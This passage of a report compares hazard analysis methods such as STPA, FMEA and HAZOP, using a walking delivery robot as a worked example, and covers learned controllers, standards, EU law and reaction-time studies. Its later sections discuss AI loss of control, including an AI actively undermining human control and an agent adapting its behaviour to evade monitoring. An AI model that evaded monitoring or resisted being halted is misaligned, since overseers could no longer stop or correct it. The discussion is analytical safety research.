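An STPA hazard is a state of the whole system, so a dead radio does not belong on this list, and individual components are left for later. The analyst also inverts each hazard to get a constraint, for example that the robot must never move into a person.

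The second step is to draw the control structure. For this robot, the operator is at the top, followed by the navigation computer, the leg controller and the legs. Downward arrows represent commands and upward arrows represent feedback, such as joint positions and video. Heikkilä and colleagues found that making such a drawing was useful in itself, because it exposed connections that a design had not yet defined. Here, no arrow runs from passers-by to the robot, so when the link drops, the only people close enough to act cannot give it a command. This suggests requiring a stop button on the robot's back that makes it sit down gently.

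In the third step, the analyst takes each command in the drawing and looks for unsafe control actions, commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four kinds. A command can be unsafe because the controller:

1. does not give it;
2. gives it;
3. gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
4. stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

The following table applies all four to the stop command that the navigation computer sends to the leg controller.

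| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | No stop when the link is down and a person is in the way | H1 | Stop on every loss of link, whatever the obstacle sensors report |
| Given | Stop while the robot is crossing a tramline | H3 | Keep the robot off tramlines |
| Too late | Stop five seconds after the last message, with a person less than six metres ahead | H1 | Order the stop within half a second |
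| Wrong order | Power off before the robot has sat down | H2 | Cut power only when the body rests on the ground |
| Stopped too soon | Stop ends as soon as the link returns, with someone leaning on the robot | H1 | Stay stopped until the operator has checked the video and sent a new command |

The late stop matters most. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot covers six metres in the five seconds the designers allowed, and nobody can stop it remotely during that time. The fault tree above left out the late stop because it contained only failures, and here the link monitor works as designed. The link drops once in 100 hours and the sensors miss one person in 50, which gives a collision every 5,000 hours. That is about 20 times as often as everything else in the tree combined. Some people in the robot's path would step aside, but the same is true of the other collisions.

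This illustrates how the methods can complement one another. STPA has no step for calculating that figure, and the fault tree gave a reassuring number because it omitted an important cause.

### A collision in which nothing fails

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the hazards could come about. The *STPA Handbook* divides them into two groups. Either a controller issues an unsafe command, or it issues a safe one that the machine does not receive or carry out properly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses the same division when it applies STPA to AI systems. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) also apply STPA to AI systems in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

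The walking robot's stop command can go wrong in the second way. The navigation computer sends the command half a second after the last message, but the leg controller cannot halt the robot in mid-stride without tipping it over, so the robot takes two more steps of 40 centimetres each. It has already walked 60 centimetres while the link monitor waited, so it travels 1.4 metres in total after the last message. The designers therefore have to slow the robot down in crowds or shorten the wait again, and a shorter wait makes it stop more often for harmless gaps in the signal.

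An operator can send an unsafe command even if the designers have met every requirement so far. Suppose the link drops and the robot stops. A child comes up to pat it and stands against its chest. When the link returns, the operator checks the video before sending a new command, as the rules require. But the robot stored its video during the gap so that no footage would be lost, and it now sends the stored images in order. The operator sees an empty pavement, as it was several seconds earlier, and sends "walk". The robot walks into the child because its obstacle sensors ignore anything within 40 centimetres, where its own front legs swing.

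In this example, the radio, video, sensors and legs all work as specified, and the operator follows the rules. The error is that the operator's process model is several seconds out of date. An FMEA would miss the collision because no part fails. A HAZOP team could find it by applying the guide word "late" to the video as well as to the commands.

The scenario leads to three requirements. The operator's screen must go blank when the image is more than half a second old. The robot must reject a "walk" command from an operator who was looking at an old image. Before its first step, while its legs are still, the robot must check the space directly in front of its chest.

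### Comparing the methods on real systems

An invented example can favour whichever method its author likes. Leveson and Thomas claim in the *Handbook* that in every evaluation against older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios that those methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. They refer readers to workshop presentations for some of these evaluations. Heikkilä and colleagues object that the *Handbook* gives no direct references to support the claim.

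Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA carried out earlier comparisons themselves. One, of a procedure that lets aircraft over the ocean change altitude, found 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents. This is a real gain for the procedure, but weak evidence of how well STPA works when other people use it.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in a controlled experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For each method, they had two hours of training and then two hours for the analysis, which ended with a joint list of software safety requirements.

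| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant, but they come from nine group reports, three for each method. The researchers had no independent list of correct requirements, so they measured each method against the total from all three methods. The three shares add up to 100%, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or the researchers counted duplicates separately. Either way, a group could score well by writing down more requirements.

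The groups using STPA reported about 36% more than the FMEA groups but took 23% more time, so their advantage per hour was small. This contradicts the claim that STPA takes less time, at least for beginners. The STPA groups used an average of 116 of the 120 minutes available, so some may have run out of time. If so, the experiment understates what they could have found.

Sulaman and colleagues got a more even result when they compared STPA and FMEA on a car's forward collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher used STPA and listed 22 hazards. Another, who had not seen those results, used FMEA and listed 21. They estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time.

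In the article's matched list, 13 of the FMEA hazards corresponded to 11 of the STPA hazards, leaving 8 that only the FMEA analyst found and 11 that only the STPA analyst found. (The article's text gives 9 for STPA, apparently by subtracting 13 from the STPA total of 22.) Of the 30 separate hazards, the STPA analyst missed about a quarter and the FMEA analyst more than a third.

Each analyst also missed a form of lost control that the other listed. The FMEA analyst missed unneeded automatic braking triggered by a false signal. The STPA analyst missed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which would keep the driver from taking over and had a priority number of 80, the joint highest in the FMEA table. The STPA list gave more detailed causes, including delayed and missing messages. Because only one analyst used each method, nobody can tell how much of these differences is due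 to the method and how much to the person.

Heikkilä and colleagues studied a system more like the walking robot. Its driverless carriers move shipping containers around a port, on roads they share with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers analysed it with STPA and two with HAZOP, and both teams took about the same time. The researchers reported no counts, but judged that the two methods led to mostly similar scenarios. Both methods handled delayed and out-of-order commands well, probably because STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action closely resemble HAZOP's guide words. The teams had also exchanged some ideas at the start, which may have made their results more similar.

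They did find that STPA and HAZOP draw people's attention to different things. STPA covers systems that work as designed and still cause a hazard, and it includes the feedback that shows a controller whether the machine has carried out a command. HAZOP users can overlook that feedback. But STPA required a much better understanding of the method than HAZOP did, and its long written entries sometimes hindered group work.

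STPA seems worth adding to the older methods for runaway behaviour, because analysts using it explicitly look for delayed feedback and mistaken process models. However, none of these studies shows that it can replace those methods. A team that used only STPA on the collision-avoidance system might have missed the case where the driver cannot regain control of the brakes.

### Missing probabilities, differing analysts and long lists

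The most common complaint about STPA is that it gives no probabilities. It doesn't rank hazards either, so it doesn't help a manager with 50 requirements and money for 10 choose among them. Leveson argues in the *Handbook* that probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software and people don't behave randomly. She also cites the manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries, which calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

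That is a good reason to distrust a particular number, but numbers are still useful. Engineers can measure how often radio links drop, and for the walking robot, the estimate of one collision in 5,000 hours showed which requirement to meet first. HAZOP has the same gap as STPA. Its standard suggests filling the gap with a fault tree or an event tree, which also works for STPA. Engineers can also rate an unsafe control action from the list for severity, exposure and avoidability under one of the machinery or vehicle standards.

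STPA also depends on the analyst, who decides what to include in the control structure and in how much detail. Heikkilä and colleagues found it very challenging to check whether a drawing of the control structure was complete. If the drawing of the walking robot had left out the stored video, nobody would have found the scenario with the child. Even experts leave gaps. A radiation therapy example in the *Handbook* includes the hazard that somebody other than the patient is exposed to radiation, but does not link it to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient".

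In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure for writing loss scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers check the scenarios for gaps. This should make the last step more consistent, but the procedure starts from a finished control structure, so it cannot make up for a connection the analyst left out. The older methods also depend on judgement, as the wide spread of ratings in the study by Malm and colleagues showed.

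The length of the lists is a more practical problem. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions. Each action can be unsafe in four ways, each with four types of loss scenario, so the analysis may produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. They call this growth potentially exponential, but by their figures it is proportional to the number of control actions, since each new one adds at most 4 unsafe control actions and 16 scenarios.

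Supporters of STPA, whose work Sulaman and colleagues summarise, say that an analyst also doesn't have to write every scenario in full, and can stop refining a cause once an effective countermeasure is available. Once the designers decide to keep the walking robot off tramlines, they no longer need to study all the ways it might stop on one. In FMEA, by contrast, the analyst begins with every possible failure of every part, including failures that could never hurt anyone.

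### Tools that fill in the lists

Large language models can write such lists in minutes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system from the *Handbook*, lists of losses and hazards, and some examples, then asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions to be correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of the 50 scenarios to be correct and useful. Earlier studies with older models had found that about half of the output or less was correct.

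The score for the scenarios is too high. The researchers had left hazards from other systems in the list, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about these. The judges accepted all 22 as correct and useful, although they have nothing to do with wheel brakes. Without them, the score falls to 27 out of 50. The *Handbook* is also public, so the model may have seen the example in training. A more basic limit is that the test measured how many of the model's items were right, not how many real hazards it missed. Missed hazards matter more because they can kill someone, while a useless item only wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

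The same researchers also used the model to link hazards to losses in five of the *Handbook*'s examples. It reproduced all of the *Handbook*'s links and suggested some extra ones, including the link missing from the radiation example. This may be the better use for such a tool at present, since an engineer can check a suggested link in seconds.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, constrain the language model to keep it from missing items. An ordinary program creates one slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip one without explanation. The researchers ran the program with five models on a car's emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions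 per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183.

The fourfold difference can arise even though the program creates every slot, because the slots come from a control structure that the model draws up from a short description. The result is complete only with respect to that structure, and human analysts' work has the same weakness. When the researchers repeated the runs with different random seeds, the number of unsafe control actions from a given model usually varied by 12% or less. The choice of model therefore matters much more than chance, just as the choice of analyst does.

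Running several models provides a way to check their answers against each other, but the answers are hard to compare. An early version of the program reported total disagreement between models because they used different names for the same controller. The current version matches entries by the words they share, so it still misses many that express the same idea in different words.

Tetteh and colleagues also list errors that a human analyst would be less likely to make. A model may cite a safety standard that does not exist, or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". They wrote 21 rules against these errors and tested them on 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers. The average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The program also recorded "not applicable" in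 eight slots where one model's answers broke off, and noted the problem in its log. A reader who doesn't check the log could mistake a missing answer for a judgement that the command is safe.

These tools produce long lists quickly, but somebody still has to read them. If an engineer spends five minutes on each entry, 183 unsafe control actions take about 15 hours and 45 take less than four. A longer list is not necessarily better, and the test on the three systems did not establish how many entries were correct. Stronger models will probably help. When the researchers had the program analyse its own design, a pair of more capable models recovered all eight safety principles they had derived for such tools, and a weaker pair recovered three.

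For the walking robot, the program would certainly create a slot for cases where giving the "walk" command is unsafe. Whether a model would fill that slot with the child and the delayed video depends largely on the description it receives. The description would have to include the facts that the robot stores its video when the link drops and that its sensors ignore the nearest 40 centimetres.

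## Hazard analysis when the controller has learned its behaviour

Analysts could find the walking robot's five-second wait and 40-centimetre blind spot because engineers had written both into the design. A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by engineers, so much of what the machine will do is not written down anywhere. Analysts can still use STPA to study the controller's commands and feedback. But they no longer have the list of failure modes that FMEA requires or the specification that HAZOP requires, and they can be less confident that the machine will behave in new conditions as it did in tests. Standards bodies have responded by shifting attention to training data, limits on operation and safeguards that don't use AI. The older methods are least useful when the controller is a general-purpose AI system, because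 nobody has a useful failure rate for one.

### What training takes away

Suppose the robot's designers replace its obstacle detector with a neural network, a program containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. They train it on camera images that people have labelled "person ahead" or "clear", using a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The designers then freeze the weights and install the network. All the training images came from streets in summer. In the first snowfall, a man in a pale coat kneels to tie his shoe, the network classifies the image as "clear", and the robot walks into him.

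An FMEA of this robot would still cover the camera and the computer, which can fail like any other hardware. It would record nothing useful about the weights, because none of them broke and no engineer can tell which ones matter for detecting kneeling men. The main international guidance on the problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes the weights of such networks as often too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify.

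A HAZOP team looks for ways a machine might deviate from its intended design, so it needs a description of that design. With the old detector, a reviewer could look up the smallest obstacle it would react to and check whether a kneeling man was larger. The network has no such threshold to look up. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data replaces a formal specification, so "what is not in the data cannot be learned". The network may also learn what is in the data imperfectly.

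Retraining with winter images to repair this fault can weaken the protection against other hazards, because it also changes the weights that detect everyone else. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design the protections against different hazards so that they don't interfere, and test each one separately. The leg controller's timer, for instance, has no effect on the check for people in front of the robot's chest.

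Testing the network also depends more on statistics. Testers of an ordinary program can check its branches one by one, because they correspond roughly to the parts of the problem. A network has no such branches, so the designers have to run it on many examples and count the errors. Suppose they want to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one person in 10,000. If it misses nobody in *n* independent encounters, *n* must be large enough that a network with exactly that miss rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

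(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 30,000

A company could manage a test of 30,000 encounters. But if only one in 1,000 takes place in snow, the test includes about 30 snowy ones, and 30 successes show only that the network misses fewer than about one person in ten when it snows. Strictly, the designers need a new test after retraining. They may also need one as clothing, vehicles and street furniture change, because a network trained on last year's pedestrians can then perform worse, a problem engineers call drift.

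### Standards for hazards without a fault

If the robot were a car, its collision with the kneeling man would fall under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard deals with "functional insufficiencies", whereas ISO 26262 deals with faults. These insufficiencies are either gaps in what the designers specified or components that work as built but perform too poorly. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse and remote operation, so it would naturally apply to a remote operator who acts on stale video. It is meant for functions that rely on awareness of the surroundings and excludes well-established ones such as airbags. A second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, so the 2022 edition remains in force.

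Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 was written mainly for machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts the first for AI that malfunctions and extends the second for AI that performs inadequately. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. Its drafters concluded that AI was changing too fast, and had too many uses in cars, for detailed requirements. Instead, they ask each manufacturer to build an assurance argument, which uses evidence to show that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe enough. The manufacturer must keep re-evaluating this argument while the vehicle is in use. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the same loop for requirements, which developers derive partly from shortcomings they discover during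 operation.

ISO/PAS 8800 includes a worked STPA example but leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, so they must give the AI team a target such as "miss fewer than one person in 10,000". *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies this as a gap because the specification assumes that somebody has already converted the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for its AI component, and there is no settled way to do this for cars at automation level 3.

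The gap is wider for large language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers a vehicle in which such a model contributes to a late steering command, and finds the solutions in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete. The study rightly treats late commands as an old problem. The newer problem is whether the model's outputs reflect what people want, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers in only a few short sections.

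TR 5469 applies to any industry. Before analysis, it assigns each use of AI a level according to how the AI can affect a safety function. The examples here come from the walking robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside a safety-related system while the machine runs | Network that decides when to stop for a person |
| B | Helps only with developing that system | Tool that generates test scenes |
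| C | Has an indirect effect on a safety function | Route planner that leads the robot into crowds, so that it must stop more often |
| D | Cannot affect safety, because engineers have separated it well enough | Program that writes delivery messages |

A second scale classifies the technology. Class I is AI that existing safety standards can handle, Class II is AI that also needs extra methods, and Class III is AI for which nobody knew a suitable set of methods when the report appeared. One product can contain several classes, since engineers can use ordinary methods to review the software libraries that run a neural network, but not the network itself. At levels A to C, the scheme assumes that all learning happens during development. Level D is the only one that allows for a machine that keeps learning in use.

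For Class II, TR 5469 uses the hazard analysis to plan the data. Engineers check that the data include every hazardous situation they identified, with its reasonable variations and enough examples, and that the network gives the same answer when an image changes slightly. One situation might be a person kneeling in front of the robot, with variations such as snow, darkness and pale clothing. This makes the older hazard analysis more important, because a situation that the analysts overlook may be missing from both the training data and the tests.

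ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives guidance but sets no binding requirements. BSI, the British standards body, still lists it as current. A successor in several parts, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of DIN, the German standards body, the first part will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect people from a machine using AI. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application, and its committee draft closed for comments on 11 April 2026.

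### What EU law will require of machines that keep changing

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) goes beyond guidance, since manufacturers will have to meet its requirements to sell their machines in the EU. It has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. A manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from the intended evolution of that behaviour after sale. The control system must also meet three conditions:

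- It must not make the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space".
- It must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must be able to produce for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, to keep it safe.

Other rules in the same section apply to all machines. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command, a failed radio link must not create a hazard, and a piece held by the machine must not fall. The dropped casting and the runaway arm are therefore both violations, and the law does not rank one above the other.

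The limit on task and movement space is promising because an inspector can check it without understanding the network. The manufacturer might limit the walking robot to mapped pavements, a top speed of 1.2 metres per second and parcels below a certain weight. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that the owner often chooses a robot's tasks and working area and changes them frequently. Fitting a new arm could require wider limits. Mahler expects technical standards to settle such questions.

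The other rules are also open to interpretation. The regulation requires that correction be possible "at all times", but it sets no time limit and does not specify whether a person or a device must make the correction. Mahler notes that the regulation does not define how behaviour evolves, and infers that it probably does so through machine learning. The wording does not make clear whether a network with frozen weights counts as self-evolving. If current technology cannot meet a requirement, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

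These rules do not apply until 20 January 2027. The original text gave the date as 14 January, but a correction changed it, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. Until 2026, a machine whose safety component used machine learning could fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The main AI amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and removes most of the AI Act's direct obligations for such machines. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

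For about 18 months, then, the rules on self-evolving machines will apply without the additional requirements for high-risk AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, adds that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the regulation yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards prepared for the AI Act.

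### "Loss of control" in AI policy

Writers on AI policy use "loss of control" for events of very different severity. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* finds one EU text that applies the term to temporary deviations from intended behaviour, while other researchers reserve it for an irrecoverable loss of human oversight. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, treats loss of control as a spectrum. Barrett and colleagues collect further definitions, including those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio.

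The right-hand column shows how the definitions differ when applied to one accident, in which a robot arm with a frozen sensor injures a worker and a technician cuts the power two seconds later.

| Where the definition comes from | What counts as loss of control | Does the robot arm count? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine safety | Operators cannot correct or stop the machine in time to prevent harm | Yes |
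| EU code of practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Unclear, since nobody could redirect the arm but cutting the power worked |
| International AI Safety Report | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | No |
| *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* | People cannot reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm | Yes, if motion counts as a change |

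Two of these definitions were not meant for the arm, which isn't a general-purpose AI model, but the comparison still shows why evidence does not transfer easily between the fields. A policymaker could learn little from a thousand robot-arm accidents about how likely people are to lose control of an AI system and be unable to regain it. The absence of any such catastrophe is also not evidence that operators rarely lose control of machines for a few seconds.

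AI policy also covers cases that don't closely resemble the swinging arm. Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which the AI system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Some researchers expect a sudden takeover, while others expect people to become dependent on AI over years. A stop button helps little against gradual dependence, because there may be no moment when anyone decides to press it.

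The fields also differ on whether loss of control is itself a harm. In machine safety, it is a dangerous state that may or may not lead to injury. Barrett and colleagues cite an argument that losing control of an AI system is a psychological harm whatever happens next. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists the loss of human control over a company's software among the losses to prevent. On that view, losing the ability to stop an AI agent is already an accident, even if the agent does useful work.

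Laws already use the term "loss of control", although its meaning is not settled. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* finds neither this law nor the EU's code precise enough to guide consistent oversight. The paper's own definition is the most useful for comparison with machines because it includes the time available to prevent harm.

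### STPA studies of advanced AI

Several research groups have applied STPA to AI systems that act mainly through software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a published safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company, and finds that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. Mylius recommends STPA as a supplement to existing checks, such as tests of what a model can do.

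Barrett and colleagues wrote prompts for other analysts by going through each part of a control loop, from the controller's process model to its sensors and delays, and asking which characteristics of AI could make that part fail. They demonstrated the approach on AI agents that monitor chat messages for an imaginary national intelligence agency. They admit that the prompts cover only a simple loop during normal operation. They leave three kinds of system for later work: those with several AI agents, those that modify their own training and those with no single controller. They also leave open whether the approach would work for an AI more capable than people, since no evidence could exist yet.

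*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 study by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, is the broadest of these analyses. They imagined a generic company whose staff use an AI agent to write and change software, and assembled its control structure from public documents. They then applied STPA and two related methods, STECA and FRAM. STECA is used to find missing responsibilities and feedback in a written plan. FRAM is used to find ways in which ordinary variations in people's work can combine to reduce safety margins, even though no single step goes wrong.

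The researchers found different kinds of hazard with each method. With STECA, they found control actions with no responsible party named in the public documents. With STPA, they found a stop command that comes too late because a warning or a decision takes too long, much like the walking robot's late stop. They used FRAM to describe gradual drift, in which a series of reasonable adjustments leaves safeguards that no longer suit the system they protect. As the researchers make clear, none of this shows that a real company has these problems.

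Tetteh and colleagues applied the method to their own tool, the program that uses language models to write STPA tables. They treated the language model, the program's automatic checks and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards they found mostly concern evidence, such as a report sent out with unresolved errors, or results that nobody can trace to a particular version of the model. Such an error injures no one directly, but it could cause a hazard to be missed in the analysis of a machine that can injure people.

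The 2026 study of the coding agent acknowledges several limits. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the researchers had only descriptions of how they are supposed to work. Another team could reasonably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Language models helped suggest some of the scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. The researchers also lacked the data to estimate how likely or severe each hazard was, so they did not rank them.

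The researchers in the AI studies rejected FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP on theoretical grounds, without trying them on the same system. Yet in the car study by Sulaman and colleagues, FMEA caught hazards that STPA missed. The AI studies show that people can use STPA to identify plausible hazards in advanced AI, but not that the older methods would have found less.

### Which parts of machine safety carry over

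Of the usual methods of hazard analysis, relying on historical failure rates transfers worst to learned controllers. A fault tree for the walking robot works because engineers can count how often radio links drop. For catastrophic loss of control of an AI system, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* points out that there are no past cases to count and no agreed series of steps to assign probabilities to. The lack of past cases is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If such events occurred at random at a steady rate, five years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.6 a year. This calculation also assumes that the system stayed the same for five years, but developers replace their models far more often.

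Analysts can still use numbers for some learned controllers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* finds that its statistical methods work largely regardless of whether a component uses machine learning, provided that developers take extra care, for example over networks that fit their training data too closely. The robot's obstacle detector does one narrow job, and its designers can test it thousands of times without hurting anyone. Developers can't safely cause catastrophes to measure how often they happen, and thousands of tests of a general-purpose system may not cover the tasks its users think of next.

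Advanced AI may also violate the assumption that a component behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected, as a frozen sensor does. FRAM likewise assumes that the people and systems involved are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that an AI agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption. Analysts can still use STPA to identify which of the agent's commands would be unsafe, but they couldn't treat good behaviour in tests as a random sample of later behaviour, or multiply the failure rates of several safeguards as if the failures were independent.

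Wiener's point about time is the one that best applies to learned controllers. Analysts can compare the time needed to stop an AI agent with the time the agent needs to do harm, just as they would for a robot arm. They can do this without knowing how the controller works or whether its behaviour came from rules or from training.

Independent safeguards also carry over, though less consistently from one machine to another. A distance sensor that stops the walking robot whenever something is within a metre would protect the kneeling man without having to recognise him. Engineers can write the sensor's specification on one page, list its failure modes and measure how often it fails, so the older methods work again for that part of the machine. This is possible because the danger depends on a distance that a cheap device can measure. When an AI agent edits software, a harmful change may look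 much like a useful one, and no equally simple measurement distinguishes them.

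## Experiments on whether a person can stop a runaway machine

The ratings for machines and cars depend partly on whether somebody could get out of the way or stop the machine in time. To test whether people can stop a machine in time, researchers have made robots move unexpectedly in front of volunteers. On average the volunteers took between a quarter and half a second to react, which is usually fast enough to stop a slow arm at close range, but not an arm moving at a metre per second, as the one with the frozen sensor did. The volunteers knew that something would go wrong, so a technician busy with other work would probably do worse.

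The evidence is limited. *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications* (Beauchamp and Stobbe, 1995) found only 11 studies of how people perform around robots, and most of the robot experiments described here had about ten participants.

### How far the arm travels first

In 1984 Sugimoto and colleagues tested how people react when a robot moves the wrong way during programming. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) describes the experiment. Each of the 11 subjects pressed a button on a teach pendant, the handheld unit for programming a robot, to make the arm rise. The arm came toward them instead, as if they had pressed "advance" by mistake, and they took an average of 0.53 seconds to stop it by letting go of the button.

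A safe speed also has to protect people who react slowly, so Japanese safety guidance used a reaction time of 1.42 seconds, the average plus two standard deviations. At the guidance's proposed speed of 14 centimetres per second, the arm would travel 19.8 centimetres in that time. A worker might put their face 20 to 30 centimetres from the tool to see it clearly, so the arm would just miss them.

That sum assumes that the robot stops the instant the person reacts. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, adds two further delays, the time the controller takes to respond and the time the brakes take to halt the arm. With those included, the distance is:

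distance = speed × (reaction time + controller delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The table is calculated for a controller delay of 0.1 seconds and brakes that slow the arm by 2 metres per second every second. Both figures are invented, and real ones vary with the robot and its load.

| Arm speed | Travel in 0.53 s | Travel in 1.42 s | Controller and brakes | Total for the slow reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
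| 14 cm/s | 7 cm | 20 cm | 2 cm | 22 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 13 cm | 36 cm | 4 cm | 40 cm |
| 1 m/s | 53 cm | 142 cm | 35 cm | 177 cm |

Even at 14 centimetres per second, the arm moves far enough during the machine's own delay to touch a face 20 centimetres away. At 1 metre per second, it travels more than half a metre before the average person reacts. The brakes also matter more at high speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

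Helander and Karwan are too confident when they write that the 14-centimetre limit could protect "virtually any operator" who tried to stop the robot. The two figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the average. If the times followed a normal distribution, about one in eight would be below zero, meaning that the person reacted before the robot moved. The real distribution must therefore have a long tail of slow reactions, and more people may exceed 1.42 seconds than the one in 44 expected under a normal distribution. Eleven subjects are too few to estimate how many.

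### Perceiving, deciding and moving

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide a person's response into three stages:

reaction time = perception time + decision time + movement time

Perception time is the time a person takes to see the movement and recognise that it may be dangerous. The researchers suggest about 0.05 seconds for a movement that is very easy to see and 0.3 seconds for one that is barely noticeable. The time depends on the arm's speed, size and contrast with the background, and on what else the person is doing.

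For the movement of the hand to the stop button, they use a version of Fitts' law, a formula relating the time for a reach to its distance and the size of the target:

movement time = constant × log₂(distance ÷ button size + 0.5)

The constant is between 0.07 and 0.12 seconds. If the hand is 20 centimetres from a button 2.5 centimetres wide, the logarithm is about 3.1 and the reach takes between 0.22 and 0.37 seconds.

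The time available is the distance between the person and the arm divided by the arm's speed. (The paper prints this fraction upside down.) At 25 centimetres per second, an arm 30 centimetres away arrives in 1.2 seconds. A person can fail by responding too late or by wrongly deciding that the movement is harmless, so:

probability of contact = probability of a late response + probability of a wrong decision

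The researchers model the decision with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people distinguish a signal from background noise. Here the signal is a dangerous movement and the noise is the robot's normal motion. A person who stops the robot at the slightest oddity will rarely miss a dangerous movement but will often stop the line for nothing. The best threshold depends on how common danger is and what each kind of mistake costs:

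threshold = (safe movements ÷ dangerous movements) × (cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a missed danger)

The threshold is a ratio of likelihoods. At a threshold of 10, the person should stop the robot only if what they see is at least ten times as likely during a dangerous movement as during a safe one.

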